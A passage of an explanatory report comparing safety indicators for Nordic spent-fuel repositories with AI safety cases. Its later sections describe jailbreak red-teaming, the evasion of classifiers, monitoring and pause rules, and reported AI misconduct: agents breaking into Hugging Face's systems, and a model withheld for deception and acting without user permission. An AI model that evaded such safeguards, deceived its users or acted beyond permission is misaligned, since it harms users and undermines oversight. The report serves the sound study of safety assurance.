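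SKB tested the process by making 20 lid welds at a rate of one a day. It reported that every weld stayed within the window, although its data include a tool depth of 1.6 millimetres, which is over the limit of 1.5. The only type of flaw it found in these welds was joint line hooking, where stirring bends the remains of the original joint into the weld. The hooks were 1.4 to 5.4 millimetres deep, and a better tool later reduced their depth to between 0.4 and 1.5 millimetres. Welds made outside the window or with a poorer tool sometimes also contained wormholes, which are cavities measuring up to 10 millimetres in the direction of the shell's thickness.

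Inspectors look for both kinds of flaw, hooks and wormholes, with ultrasound and X-rays. SKB and BAM, the German federal institute for materials testing, compared the inspection results with welds they had cut open. They expressed reliability as the size of flaw that inspectors would find at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. This size was about 4 millimetres for hooks with ultrasound, about 6 millimetres for wormholes with ultrasound, and about 4 millimetres for wormholes with X-rays.

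An undetected 4-millimetre hook at the thinnest permitted weld would leave 43.5 millimetres of copper. At a constant corrosion rate, this would last about 7% less time than the 47 millimetres in SKB's corrosion calculation. A 10-millimetre wormhole would shorten the time by about 20%, but it would have to go undetected in both the process records and the inspection. The effect on strength needs separate analysis, because a hook also acts as a notch when the copper is under load.

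The detection limits for the rest of the shell are less certain. Real flaws were so rare in the trial tubes and lids that SKB and BAM had to use artificial ones, mainly flat-bottomed drilled holes. They concluded that ultrasound could find flaws of 5 millimetres, but a thin, tilted crack may reflect sound less well than a drilled hole.

SKB provisionally limited the average grain size of the copper to 360 micrometres because coarse grains weaken the ultrasonic signal used for inspection.

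Measuring only the ends of an insert can miss a bend in its fuel channels. The foundries measured how well the steel channels were centred at the top and bottom of five cast iron inserts, and all five passed. Ultrasound along the whole length then showed that the channels were slightly banana-shaped. Three inserts exceeded the 5-millimetre limit in the manufacturing specification, though all met the 10-millimetre limit in the reference design. SKB cut the inserts open and found that the ultrasonic measurements were accurate to about one millimetre.

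Some properties cannot be checked on every canister. SKB does not test creep during routine manufacturing because some creep tests take years. It relies on earlier tests of the same grade of copper, in which samples stretched by an average of 46 to 49% before breaking. The required minimum is 15%. Chemical composition is easier to sample. Ten trial lids contained an average of 0.53 parts per million of hydrogen, close to the limit of 0.6, and SKB planned to find out why. Welds made in air contained about 11 parts per million of oxygen on average, while one made in argon contained 1.8.

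A canister that fails an inspection or may have been damaged in transport goes back to the encapsulation plant for investigation. In 2010, SKB had not yet chosen methods for measuring the final thickness of the tube and lid, or decided which surface defects it would accept.

### Buffer mass and density

At installation, crews check the buffer by calculating its average dry density:

dry density = dry mass of clay installed ÷ (volume of hole − volume of canister)

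The buffer's dry density can be calculated from the weight of the blocks, rings and pellets, minus the water in them, and the measured dimensions of the deposition hole. SKB accepts values from about 1,480 to 1,640 kilograms per cubic metre, which leaves a margin of about 5% either side of the midpoint for manufacturing and measurement errors combined.

The calculated density of the clay is most sensitive to the measured diameter of the hole. If a hole 1.75 metres wide is one centimetre wider than recorded, the clay beside the canister will be about 1.8% less dense than calculated. An error of three centimetres would use up the whole tolerance. Assuming 17% water in clay that contains 18% would cause an error of less than 1%. The quantity of pellets used provides a check on the diameter, since a hole wider than recorded would take more of them to fill.

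Crews can replace an underweight or damaged block before they lower it. If a hole is too wide, they can recalculate how much clay it needs or leave the hole unused. Mistakes are harder to correct once the canister is in place, so they have to measure the hole first.

These checks give the average density at each level of the hole. As the clay swells, some parts will become denser than others, and only calculations or tests in which the clay is dug up can show by how much.

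### Water flowing into a deposition hole

SKB's inflow limit of 150 cubic metres is a total, but geologists can only measure the rate at which water enters an open hole. Converting the limit to a rate requires an estimate of how long the inflow will last. The limit corresponds to about 0.29 litres a minute if the inflow lasts one year, and about 0.03 litres a minute if it lasts ten.

An inflow of 0.1 litres a minute is measurable, since it raises the water level in an empty deposition hole by about 2.5 millimetres an hour. However, evaporation can hide a slow seep, and a nearby open tunnel may draw water away from the hole. The inflow could then increase once that tunnel is filled, so a single early reading is weak evidence.

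Rejecting holes with too much inflow guards against early erosion. Inflow measurements are a poorer guide to the flow during an ice age, when different water pressures could drive water through fractures where it barely moves today.

### What full-scale tests can show

In 2001 and 2003, SKB installed six full-size deposition holes in its Prototype Repository, about 450 metres down at Äspö. Electric heaters in the canisters took the place of spent fuel. SKB dug out the two outer holes in 2011, after about eight years, and found that the clay had wetted unevenly and parts of it were still not saturated.

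The clay beside one canister has to take up about a cubic metre of water. If a hole receives one litre a month, this takes more than 80 years, and in tighter rock it can take centuries. Researchers could speed up the wetting by adding water artificially, but they would then no longer be testing how the rock supplies water to the clay.

The Prototype Repository therefore could not show whether the buffer meets the limits on hydraulic conductivity and swelling pressure once it is fully saturated. It was better suited to checking temperature, because the canisters heat the clay most within the first few decades and researchers know how much power the heaters use. However, six canisters warm one another less than thousands would, so the test checks the heat calculation only for a small group, and SKB still has to calculate the peak temperature for the full repository. The tunnel fill, a mixture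 of bentonite and crushed rock, also differed from the current design.

Posiva began its own full-scale test at Onkalo in 2018, with two heated canisters, the buffer, the backfill and a plug. Its main value is showing that crews can install the parts together underground, but it also provides data on early heating and wetting. Like the Prototype Repository, it is far too short to test erosion by glacial meltwater, the load from an ice sheet or the slow corrosion of copper by sulphide. The LOT packages at Äspö ran for 20 years, but they were smaller than a real deposition hole.

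A successful installation test also does not guarantee that a facility is well run. In the spring of 2025, STUK's *Huolellinen käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituksen valmistelu ja valvonta vievät aikaa* (2025) reported that most of the trial-run reports for Posiva's safety-classified systems had not arrived, so the regulator could not assess the trial run as a whole. STUK had placed Posiva's organisation under closer supervision the previous autumn. It assessed the facility favourably in August 2026.

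### Instruments inside the barriers

Two European research projects, MoDeRn (2009–2013) and its successor Modern2020 (2015–2019), examined how operators could monitor a repository after placing the waste in it. Both treated monitoring as a way to support decisions during the decades of operation, while safety continues to depend on the barriers.

A sensor in the buffer has to survive heat, salty water and several megapascals of swelling pressure, and nobody can take it out to repair or recalibrate it. Many sensors in underground tests have failed within years. A sensor that lasted 30 years would cover 0.003% of the million-year assessment period.

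Instruments placed in the clay buffer can weaken it. Water could flow along a cable through the clay, which is meant to prevent such flow. Researchers have therefore developed wireless sensors, but their batteries and metal casings remain in the clay. Operators can avoid these problems by monitoring from the surrounding rock, where the signals are harder to interpret, or by instrumenting only a few holes that contain heated dummy canisters. Results from dummy holes are of little use for detecting a rare fault in another hole.

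Even harmless sensors may be of little use to the operator. If 2% of 1,000 sensors began giving believable but wrong readings each year, they would produce 20 false alarms a year. In SKB's central calculation, 19 of 6,000 deposition holes lose their clay protection in a million years, so almost every alarm would come from a faulty sensor. Digging up a sound canister to investigate would carry its own risks.

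Modern2020 developed a procedure for choosing what to monitor, based partly on whether a quantity will change measurably, whether a technique exists to measure it, and whether the result would be useful. Temperature meets these criteria well, but copper thickness meets them poorly. At 9 nanometres a year, the rate in the earlier example of an exposed canister, corrosion would take about 33,000 years to remove 0.3 millimetres, which is the uncertainty in SKB's thickness measurements.

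### How far the indicators are measurable

The evidence for almost every indicator combines measurements of the starting state with tests and calculations.

| Indicator | Measured by installation | Tested in trials | Only calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper thickness | Thickness, weld flaws | Corrosion over years | Copper left in the far future |
| Pressure on canister | Insert dimensions, metal samples | Pressure at which canisters collapse | Load under an ice sheet |
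| Rock shear | Visible fractures | Strength of clay and metal | Size of future slips |
| Buffer density | Clay mass, hole volume | Early swelling | Density after erosion |
| Buffer conductivity and swelling pressure | Samples of the clay | Laboratory samples | Values in each hole over time |
| Buffer temperature | Fuel heat, canister spacing, rock properties | Heated canisters | Peak in each hole |
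| Groundwater salt content | Present composition | Effect on clay samples | Composition after meltwater arrives |
| Transport resistance | Fractures, inflow | None at full scale | Value for each flow path |

Of the safety function indicators, temperature comes closest to being measurable, because it peaks while people could still be monitoring the repository. The most important values of the other indicators occur long after closure.

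The measurements are still important, because they rule out errors that no later calculation could reveal, such as a bad weld or a hole with too little clay. Their value for long-term safety depends on the model that connects them to the criterion. If analysts have misjudged how density affects the flow of water through clay, crews could weigh every block correctly and still install a buffer that does not meet the criterion.

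## What regulators and outside reviewers said about the indicators

Most indicator values after closure are calculated, so reviewers outside SKB have to judge whether the calculations and criteria can be trusted. The two Swedish authorities that later merged into SSM began doing this before they received an application. After SKB published the SR-Can assessment in November 2006, the authorities appointed three international teams to review its site data, engineered barriers and method.

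### The 2008 review of the method

*International Expert Review of Sr-Can* (Sagar, 2008) reports the findings of the method team. The team's five members read the main report and several supporting ones, sent SKB written questions, and interviewed its staff and contractors at hearings in March 2007. The authorities had asked them how SKB divided safety among the barriers, how it showed that it had left out nothing important, how it handled uncertainty, and how it used the function indicators to choose scenarios.

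The team found no major gaps in the method and thought SKB had done "an excellent job" of evaluating long-term safety under the Swedish rules. Its main complaint was that the argument was hard to follow in places.

That complaint matters because each criterion condenses a chain of reasoning into one number. To check the upper limit on buffer density, for example, a reader has to start with the slip the canister can survive, then follow the calculated stresses in the canister, the stiffness of the clay in laboratory tests, and the density at which one particular clay is that stiff. A reader who cannot follow the whole chain can still compare a measured density with the limit, but cannot tell which assumption would change the limit if it were wrong.

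Sagar and the other members also thought SR-Can was poorly linked to the rest of SKB's work, such as research, engineering demonstrations, inspection and management. SKB's design premises and production reports later supplied part of this link. The team doubted that SKB could finish a safety case of suitable quality in time for its planned application in late 2009. SKB applied in March 2011.

None of the three teams evaluated whether the repository would be safe or whether either candidate site was acceptable. SR-Can used interim site data and was mainly a demonstration of the approach, so the favourable verdict applies to SKB's reasoning from safety functions to risk. It does not support any particular value, such as the swelling pressure limit.

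### Where the method can mislead

A system of safety functions and criteria can be incomplete, rest on poorly chosen scenarios or treat uncertainty badly, even if every calculation in it is correct.

A list of functions may miss a process. SKB's catalogue of features, events and processes covers what people in the field have already thought of, but it is less useful for a process that nobody has yet connected to the barrier in question. SKB added hydrogen embrittlement of the copper to its list for the PSAR, after the international reviews of both SR-Can and SR-Site, so the list can be incomplete even after a favourable review.

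Working backwards from lost safety functions will not produce a scenario for a threat that damages the repository without disturbing any listed function. SKB's best protection against such threats is the set of calculations in which it removes barriers entirely, because the calculated releases apply whatever caused the loss, including causes nobody has imagined. These calculations give a rough upper limit on the harm but not its likelihood.

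The two companies' lists can also be partly checked against each other. For example, only Posiva's list includes the closure. An analyst could derive scenarios from both lists and examine any that come from only one. This would miss any threat that both companies had overlooked, and they may share oversights because they have worked together for a long time.

Cautious assumptions can hide the real safety margin. In SR-Site's most severe pressure case, the canister missed its criterion, although SKB's pressure tests suggested that it could withstand about twice the load. SKB responds to this kind of objection by analysing the miss. A regulator has good reason to ask for such tests in advance, because even a real margin looks like an excuse if the company presents it only after missing a limit.

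An assumption can also be cautious for one function and optimistic for another. For example, assuming a very dense buffer is pessimistic in calculations of the force on the canister but optimistic in those of water flow. SKB therefore assumes a different state of the clay in each canister scenario, and a reviewer has to confirm that each choice is the unfavourable one for that scenario's failure.

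Readers may also treat a criterion as pass or fail, although SKB warned against this in 2004. A pass-or-fail table would count the few holes where the buffer misses its flow criterion as failures, though they have little effect on the risk. It would also pass a buffer at the upper density limit, though such a buffer has no calculated margin in the worst rock movement. SSM's advice to weigh the barrier functions together with the calculated risk reduces this danger.

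### What expert review can establish

When SKB applied for its licence, the Swedish government asked the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency to organise a second outside opinion. The agency published it as *The Post-closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden* (2012). Ten specialists, chosen to have no conflict of interest with SKB, reviewed the main SR-Site report, a range of supporting documents and literature from outside the company. SSM managed all contact between the team and SKB. Before publication, SKB and SSM could correct factual errors but could not comment on the judgements.

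The government asked whether the safety case was sufficient and credible for the licensing decision at hand, and the team concluded that it was. That conclusion applied only to that decision. The team treated SR-Site as the first in a series of increasingly complex safety studies, and expected SKB to have identified the issues by then but not to have resolved them all. SSM took the same stepwise view when it recommended a licence in 2018.

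The members divided the work by field and judged what they read against their own knowledge and international practice. They did not evaluate the calculations or individual parameter values in detail. Specialists working this way can tell whether the parts of a safety case fit together, for instance whether the canister analysis uses the swelling pressure that the clay analysis produces. They can also compare a company's list of processes with those of other programmes and judge whether the data are good enough for how the company uses them.

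Reviewers can question whether SKB's 46 data points on sulphide are enough, but only more sampling in the rock would settle the question. Hicks and colleagues were also limited by the available data when they reviewed SKB's long-term test at Äspö, and they could not rule out pitting.

Agreement among many experts is also weaker evidence than it seems, since they have mostly read the same papers. If the literature is wrong about how clay erodes in dilute water, ten reviewers will probably all accept the wrong model. Sagar had already led an international review of the interim SR-Can report in 2004. That experience would have made the second review better informed, but someone who has commented on a method during its development is perhaps less likely to question its foundations later.

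The Swedish authorities commissioned independent modelling as well as reviews of SR-Can. Modelling goes further than reading because it can expose errors in the company's code or data entry, but not mistakes in equations that both models use.

### Posiva's change of clay

Peer reviewers advise, whereas a regulator can demand more evidence and withhold its approval until it arrives. STUK did this with Posiva's clay.

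At the construction stage, STUK attached a review report to its decision on Posiva's safety case. The report gave the background to STUK's requirements and many detailed observations. Later, while STUK was reviewing Posiva's application for the operating licence, Posiva changed parts of the disposal system, including replacing the clay material in the original plans with another.

The consequences became public in December 2025, in STUK's *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* ("Disposal of spent fuel can begin once it is known to be safe"), a release about the third extension of the deadline for its opinion. STUK had by then approved most of the application. The most important remaining uncertainties concerned long-term safety, and STUK singled out the clay. Posiva had not finished showing that the clay would perform as a barrier, and the effects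 of the new material on long-term safety still needed assessment. STUK attributed the delays partly to Posiva's changes, because the company had to justify the effects of each one and show that the system still met the requirements.

STUK did not name either clay or say whether the change concerned the buffer or the backfill. The two cases differ considerably because buffer clay acts directly on the canister, while backfill clay affects it mostly through the buffer.

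For a buffer clay, the table uses SKB's numbers to show which requirements would keep their values and what the company would have to measure again.

| Requirement on the buffer | Same value for a new clay? | What the company has to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic conductivity below 10⁻¹² metres per second | Yes | Conductivity over a range of densities, in fresh and salty water |
| Swelling pressure from 1 to 15 megapascals | Yes | Pressure over the same range |
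| Strength below 4 megapascals | Yes | Strength, including after calcium has replaced sodium in the clay |
| Temperature below 100 °C | Probably | How well the clay conducts heat, and which minerals could change |
| Sulphide below 0.5% by weight | Yes | Composition of the deliveries |
| Installed density | No | A new range, worked out from the other results |
| Groundwater charge above 4 millimoles per litre | Not necessarily | Erosion of the new clay in dilute water |

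Most of the work is in the last column. A change of raw material brings a new density range, which changes the size of the blocks, the amount of pellets and the instructions to the crews. It therefore affects the lower-level requirements even when the performance targets stay the same.

Laboratory tests can provide much of this quickly, but full-scale evidence takes far longer because the time clay needs to take up water grows roughly with the square of its thickness. If a sample 2 centimetres thick saturates in two weeks, a buffer 35 centimetres thick would need about 300 times as long, or nearly 12 years, even with unlimited water at the rock wall. A company that changes its clay during a licence review therefore has to rely on small samples, models, and experience with other clays, as far as those clays resemble the new one.

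STUK would not write its safety assessment until it had Posiva's final safety analysis report, the technical conditions for operation and the additional analyses for the long-term safety case. It expected Posiva's answers early in 2026.

### STUK's conclusion and the conditions it proposed

In August 2026, STUK found that the licensing requirements were met, about eight months after it had described the clay question as open. Its assessment covered operation, long-term safety and the readiness of Posiva's organisation. STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000.

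STUK announced the result without explaining how Posiva had resolved the questions about the clay. Posiva's new analyses may have answered them completely, or STUK may have judged that the remaining uncertainty was small enough for a licence and could be reduced during operation. The explanation may also be a mixture of the two.

A proposed licence condition would require Posiva to update its long-term safety case within ten years of the licence so that it matches the disposal system Posiva actually uses. The condition does not mention clay, but it would be unnecessary if the existing safety case fully described the installed system and nobody expected to learn more. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026) quotes Antti Tynkkynen, STUK's project manager, as saying that the first operating experience must be used to improve safety where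 necessary.

STUK also wanted Posiva to carry out the first periodic safety assessment within the same ten years, earlier than otherwise required. As a further condition, Posiva must submit detailed plans and a long-term safety case for the separate low- and intermediate-level waste space before it starts building it. The ministry, TEM, pointed out that STUK can order corrective measures at any time during commissioning or operation.

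The government wrote both ten-year deadlines into the licence. Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year at full operation, according to World Nuclear News, so up to about 600 of the 3,300 could be underground before the update is due. The real number will probably be well below that, because operations will start slowly.

If the update led Posiva to change the density range or the clay again, it could apply the change to later holes fairly cheaply, but it would have to retrieve the canisters already in place or show that the old buffer around them was good enough. The main evidence for that would be the records of what the crews installed in each hole. The licence requires Posiva to specify and store the essential data so that the Finnish state can use them after closure, when it takes over responsibility for the fuel.

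## Indicators and thresholds in AI safety cases today

Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) have begun to adopt the safety case from older industries. Several take their definition from a British defence standard, and the term means much the same as it does for a repository. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about safety cases for frontier AI nascent.

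An AI model can do harm before its developer releases it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published sketches of AI safety cases. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible and that a safety case would ideally conclude with an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. It says a full safety case would need far more detail than these sketches and could run to hundreds of pages.

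### Inability and safeguards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two ways to argue that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot give dangerous help. The evidence comes from dangerous capability evaluations, in which testers try to get the model to complete tasks that would matter to an attacker. If the model can complete them, the developer must instead argue that its safeguards stop people from using the capability.

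Such an argument may rely on several safeguard layers:

- Developers can filter the training data, removing texts about dangerous pathogens, for example, so that the model learns less about them.
- Refusal training makes the model turn down harmful requests.
- Misuse classifiers are separate models that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones.
- Account monitoring picks out users who keep making suspicious requests, so that the developer can ban or report them.
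- Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model. A thief who had them could run the model without the classifiers or the account checks.

These layers guard against people who want to misuse a model. A model may also take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Developers guard against this with alignment training, which aims to make the model act as intended, and with monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of the model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls once the model has wider access.

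### Turning a safeguard test into a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the proposal closest to SKB's risk calculation. It works through a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore cannot make an inability case, and has to show instead that the expected harm stays below a threshold, T.

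The example concerns a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer uses refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and rewards for people who report jailbreaks, which are ways to get past the safeguards. It also updates the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

To test the safeguards, experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to know. The developer then pays a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers, to get useful answers to them. The developer records how long each tester takes and grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The indicator is the time needed to evade the safeguards for a given number of answers.

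Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for other weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks, and this determines the size of the penalty.

The developer then calculates the risk. In simplified form:

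expected harm per year = attempts per year × average chance of success × harm per success

The chance of success depends on how much time the attacker spends. The model assumes that safeguards only slow the attacker down:

chance after (w + e) days with safeguards = chance after w days without them

Here *w* is the time the attacker would need to get a given number of answers from the unprotected model, and *e* is the extra time the attacker spends evading the safeguards to get the same answers.

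In an example with invented numbers, attackers make 20 attempts a year, each lasting 60 days. Without any AI, 1% succeed. With an unprotected model, 2% would succeed after 30 days and 5% after 60. If safeguards force attackers to spend a day on evasion for each day of useful answers, attackers make only 30 days' progress in 60 days, and 2% succeed. The model then adds 0.2 successes a year, compared with 0.8 without safeguards. The safeguards would be enough for a threshold of 0.3 additional successes a year but not for one of 0.1.

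The example sets no minimum evasion time, because how long is enough depends on the number of attackers, their patience and the harm they could do. SKB likewise sets no limit on sulphide in the groundwater, because the tolerable concentration depends on the water flow. But for a particular model and threat, a developer could work backwards from T to a minimum evasion time.

The calculation also treats attempts as independent, but a universal jailbreak, which works for any request and which anyone can copy, would help all the attackers at once. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulated a sudden loss of the safeguards. The simulated risk took three months to exceed the threshold because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. The developer in the example promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which would be fast enough. However, the one-month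 limit is an arbitrary placeholder, and the three-month figure depends on the illustrative inputs.

This argument fails if an attacker needs only a few answers, or can cause harm within days of getting them. It also relies heavily on expert judgement, including about the number of attempts, the harm per success and whether the test requests are representative. Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Cautious assumptions can reduce the chance of underestimating the risk, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

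### Pairing capability thresholds with safeguard thresholds

Clymer and colleagues put the safeguard test directly into a risk calculation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, instead proposes fixed thresholds set in advance. It starts from a risk tolerance, ideally a probability of a given amount of harm per year, and translates it into thresholds for two kinds of indicator. Key risk indicators measure the source of the risk, most importantly the model's capability, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work.

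The thresholds come in pairs, so a model that reaches a certain level of capability must have safeguards that reach a corresponding level of performance. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, requires security level 3 to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the developer cannot reach the required level, it must pause development.

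The control indicators cover three areas:

| Area | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|
| Containment, mainly the security of the weights | Security level, which outside auditors should confirm |
| Deployment | Score on a jailbreak test, or number of jailbroken interactions per month |
| Assurance that a capable model will not cause harm | Share of the model's components that researchers can explain accurately enough |

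Campos and colleagues noted that nobody had yet demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models, and that the links between capability and risk were still hard to quantify. The 60% in their example therefore has a weaker basis than SKB's 5-centimetre limit on rock shear, which is based on calculations of how a canister bends.

A control indicator may also combine the effects of several safeguards in one number. This makes it easier to see whether the total protection is sufficient, but the number of jailbroken interactions, for example, does not show whether refusal training or a classifier prevents more jailbreaks. SKB also calculates a single number for the whole system, the annual risk, but gives each barrier its own indicators as well.

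In Sweden and Finland, regulators set the limit on risk or dose. Campos and colleagues think regulators should do the same for AI, through a democratic process. The US aviation regulator, for example, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. At the time of their proposal, no AI developer had explicitly stated its own risk tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the same two kinds of indicator to judge what companies have published, and recommends safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

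### Indicators that test the argument during use

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires safety performance indicators that keep testing the safety case after the product goes into use. Each indicator is a metric, backed by evidence, that a company compares with a threshold. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) says the indicators are meant to detect safety measures that may not work as the designers planned.

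Each indicator belongs to a claim in the safety case. Koopman (2021), an automated vehicle safety engineer, gives the example of a claim that the vehicle avoids pedestrians, which depends on smaller claims that it detects them and manoeuvres around them. A lagging metric, such as the number of collisions, shows that the main claim has already failed. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the number of pedestrians that one sensor missed as an example of a leading metric. If that number is higher than the safety case assumed, the argument is in doubt even if another sensor prevented every collision.

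According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, UL 4600 defines neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk.

KBS-3's indicators mostly describe a future state that nobody will observe, whereas a vehicle company can compare its indicators with daily experience. AI developers can do something similar once a model is in use. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and others proposed "dynamic safety cases" for frontier AI, which use safety performance indicators to show when a developer has to revise part of the argument. The approach works best for frequent, visible events. A developer could count jailbreaks every month, but it could not reasonably wait for several catastrophes to check its estimate of catastrophic risk.

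### What companies and regulators require in 2026

Many AI developers have published frontier safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as protocols for keeping the risks of their models at an acceptable level. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical level if it could open unprecedented ones. High capability requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical capability also requires them during development. Separate reports cover the model's capabilities and its safeguards.

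The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Like SKB's requirement that the copper have a low hydrogen content, this specifies what reviewers must examine but leaves the judgement to them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI may also change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and finds that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. SKB has no such option, because Swedish regulations set the risk limit.

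The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks signatories to define their own measurable tiers of risk and to say when they would accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's obligations under the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law, and OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company must consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. Posiva has ten years to make its first update, but its copper and clay will change far less in that time than an AI model does in six months.

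OpenAI introduced a numerical limit on a safeguard in August 2026. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and in August it found that its Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the monitoring rules that followed. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rules apply to training and tests that involve tools for any model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, so the capability threshold is relative.

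At the end of September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

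The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block a run. Live monitoring should have high recall, meaning it catches a large share of real incidents. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and do not cover a model's later use.

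The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought full implementation would be a large improvement, but not enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worried about relying on a list of known risks. SKB has the same problem with its catalogue of features, events and processes, but the behaviour of copper and clay is more stable than that of a model whose abilities change with each training run.

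By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later proposal by its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. The criteria at the first limit would focus on monitorability, or how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

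The proposed limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is an indirect indicator of a model's capability, just as clay density is an indirect indicator of pore size. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ in what they can do.

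| Proposal or commitment | Threshold on capability | Threshold on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Capability tests show whether safeguards are needed | No minimum evasion time; estimated risk must stay below T |
| Campos and colleagues, fictional example | 60% on Cybench | Security level 3 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | High and Critical | Must "sufficiently minimize" risk |
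| OpenAI's monitoring rules, August 2026 | At least as capable as Sol | Alert within 30 minutes; pause if not shown false within 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's training guidelines, September 2026 | Every frontier reinforcement learning run | High recall; automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Perplexity and other evaluations | Monitorability at the first limit |

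### How well safeguards have performed in tests

In early 2025, Anthropic published one of the most detailed safeguard tests. It had trained a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

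Anthropic then ran automated tests on an improved version with 10,000 artificial prompts. Jailbreaks succeeded in 86% of cases without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to answer rose by about 24%. The human test result therefore applies to the earlier version, and the low refusal rate to the improved one. A classifier has a window much like the buffer's, since a stricter setting blocks more attacks but also more legitimate work.

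Zero successes among 183 people is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.6%, at 95% confidence. If 1,000 people of similar skill tried, up to 16 might succeed, and just one of them could help the rest by sharing a universal jailbreak. In a public test of the improved version in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how long experts take to defeat safeguards, which is close to the indicator in Clymer and colleagues' example. In December 2025 it reported that finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. This is a large improvement, but an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once. In the illustrative calculation above, an attacker who spent seven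 hours on it would still have almost all of the 60 days left, and the chance of success would stay close to 5%. The developer would have to find and block the jailbreak quickly for the safeguards to make much difference. Novices would probably need longer than the institute's experts, unless someone gave them the method.

Developers can also withhold a model because of alignment measurements. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and more likely to go ahead without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to this regression. Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier than judging it against a fixed criterion, but the standard then depends on how safe the predecessor was.

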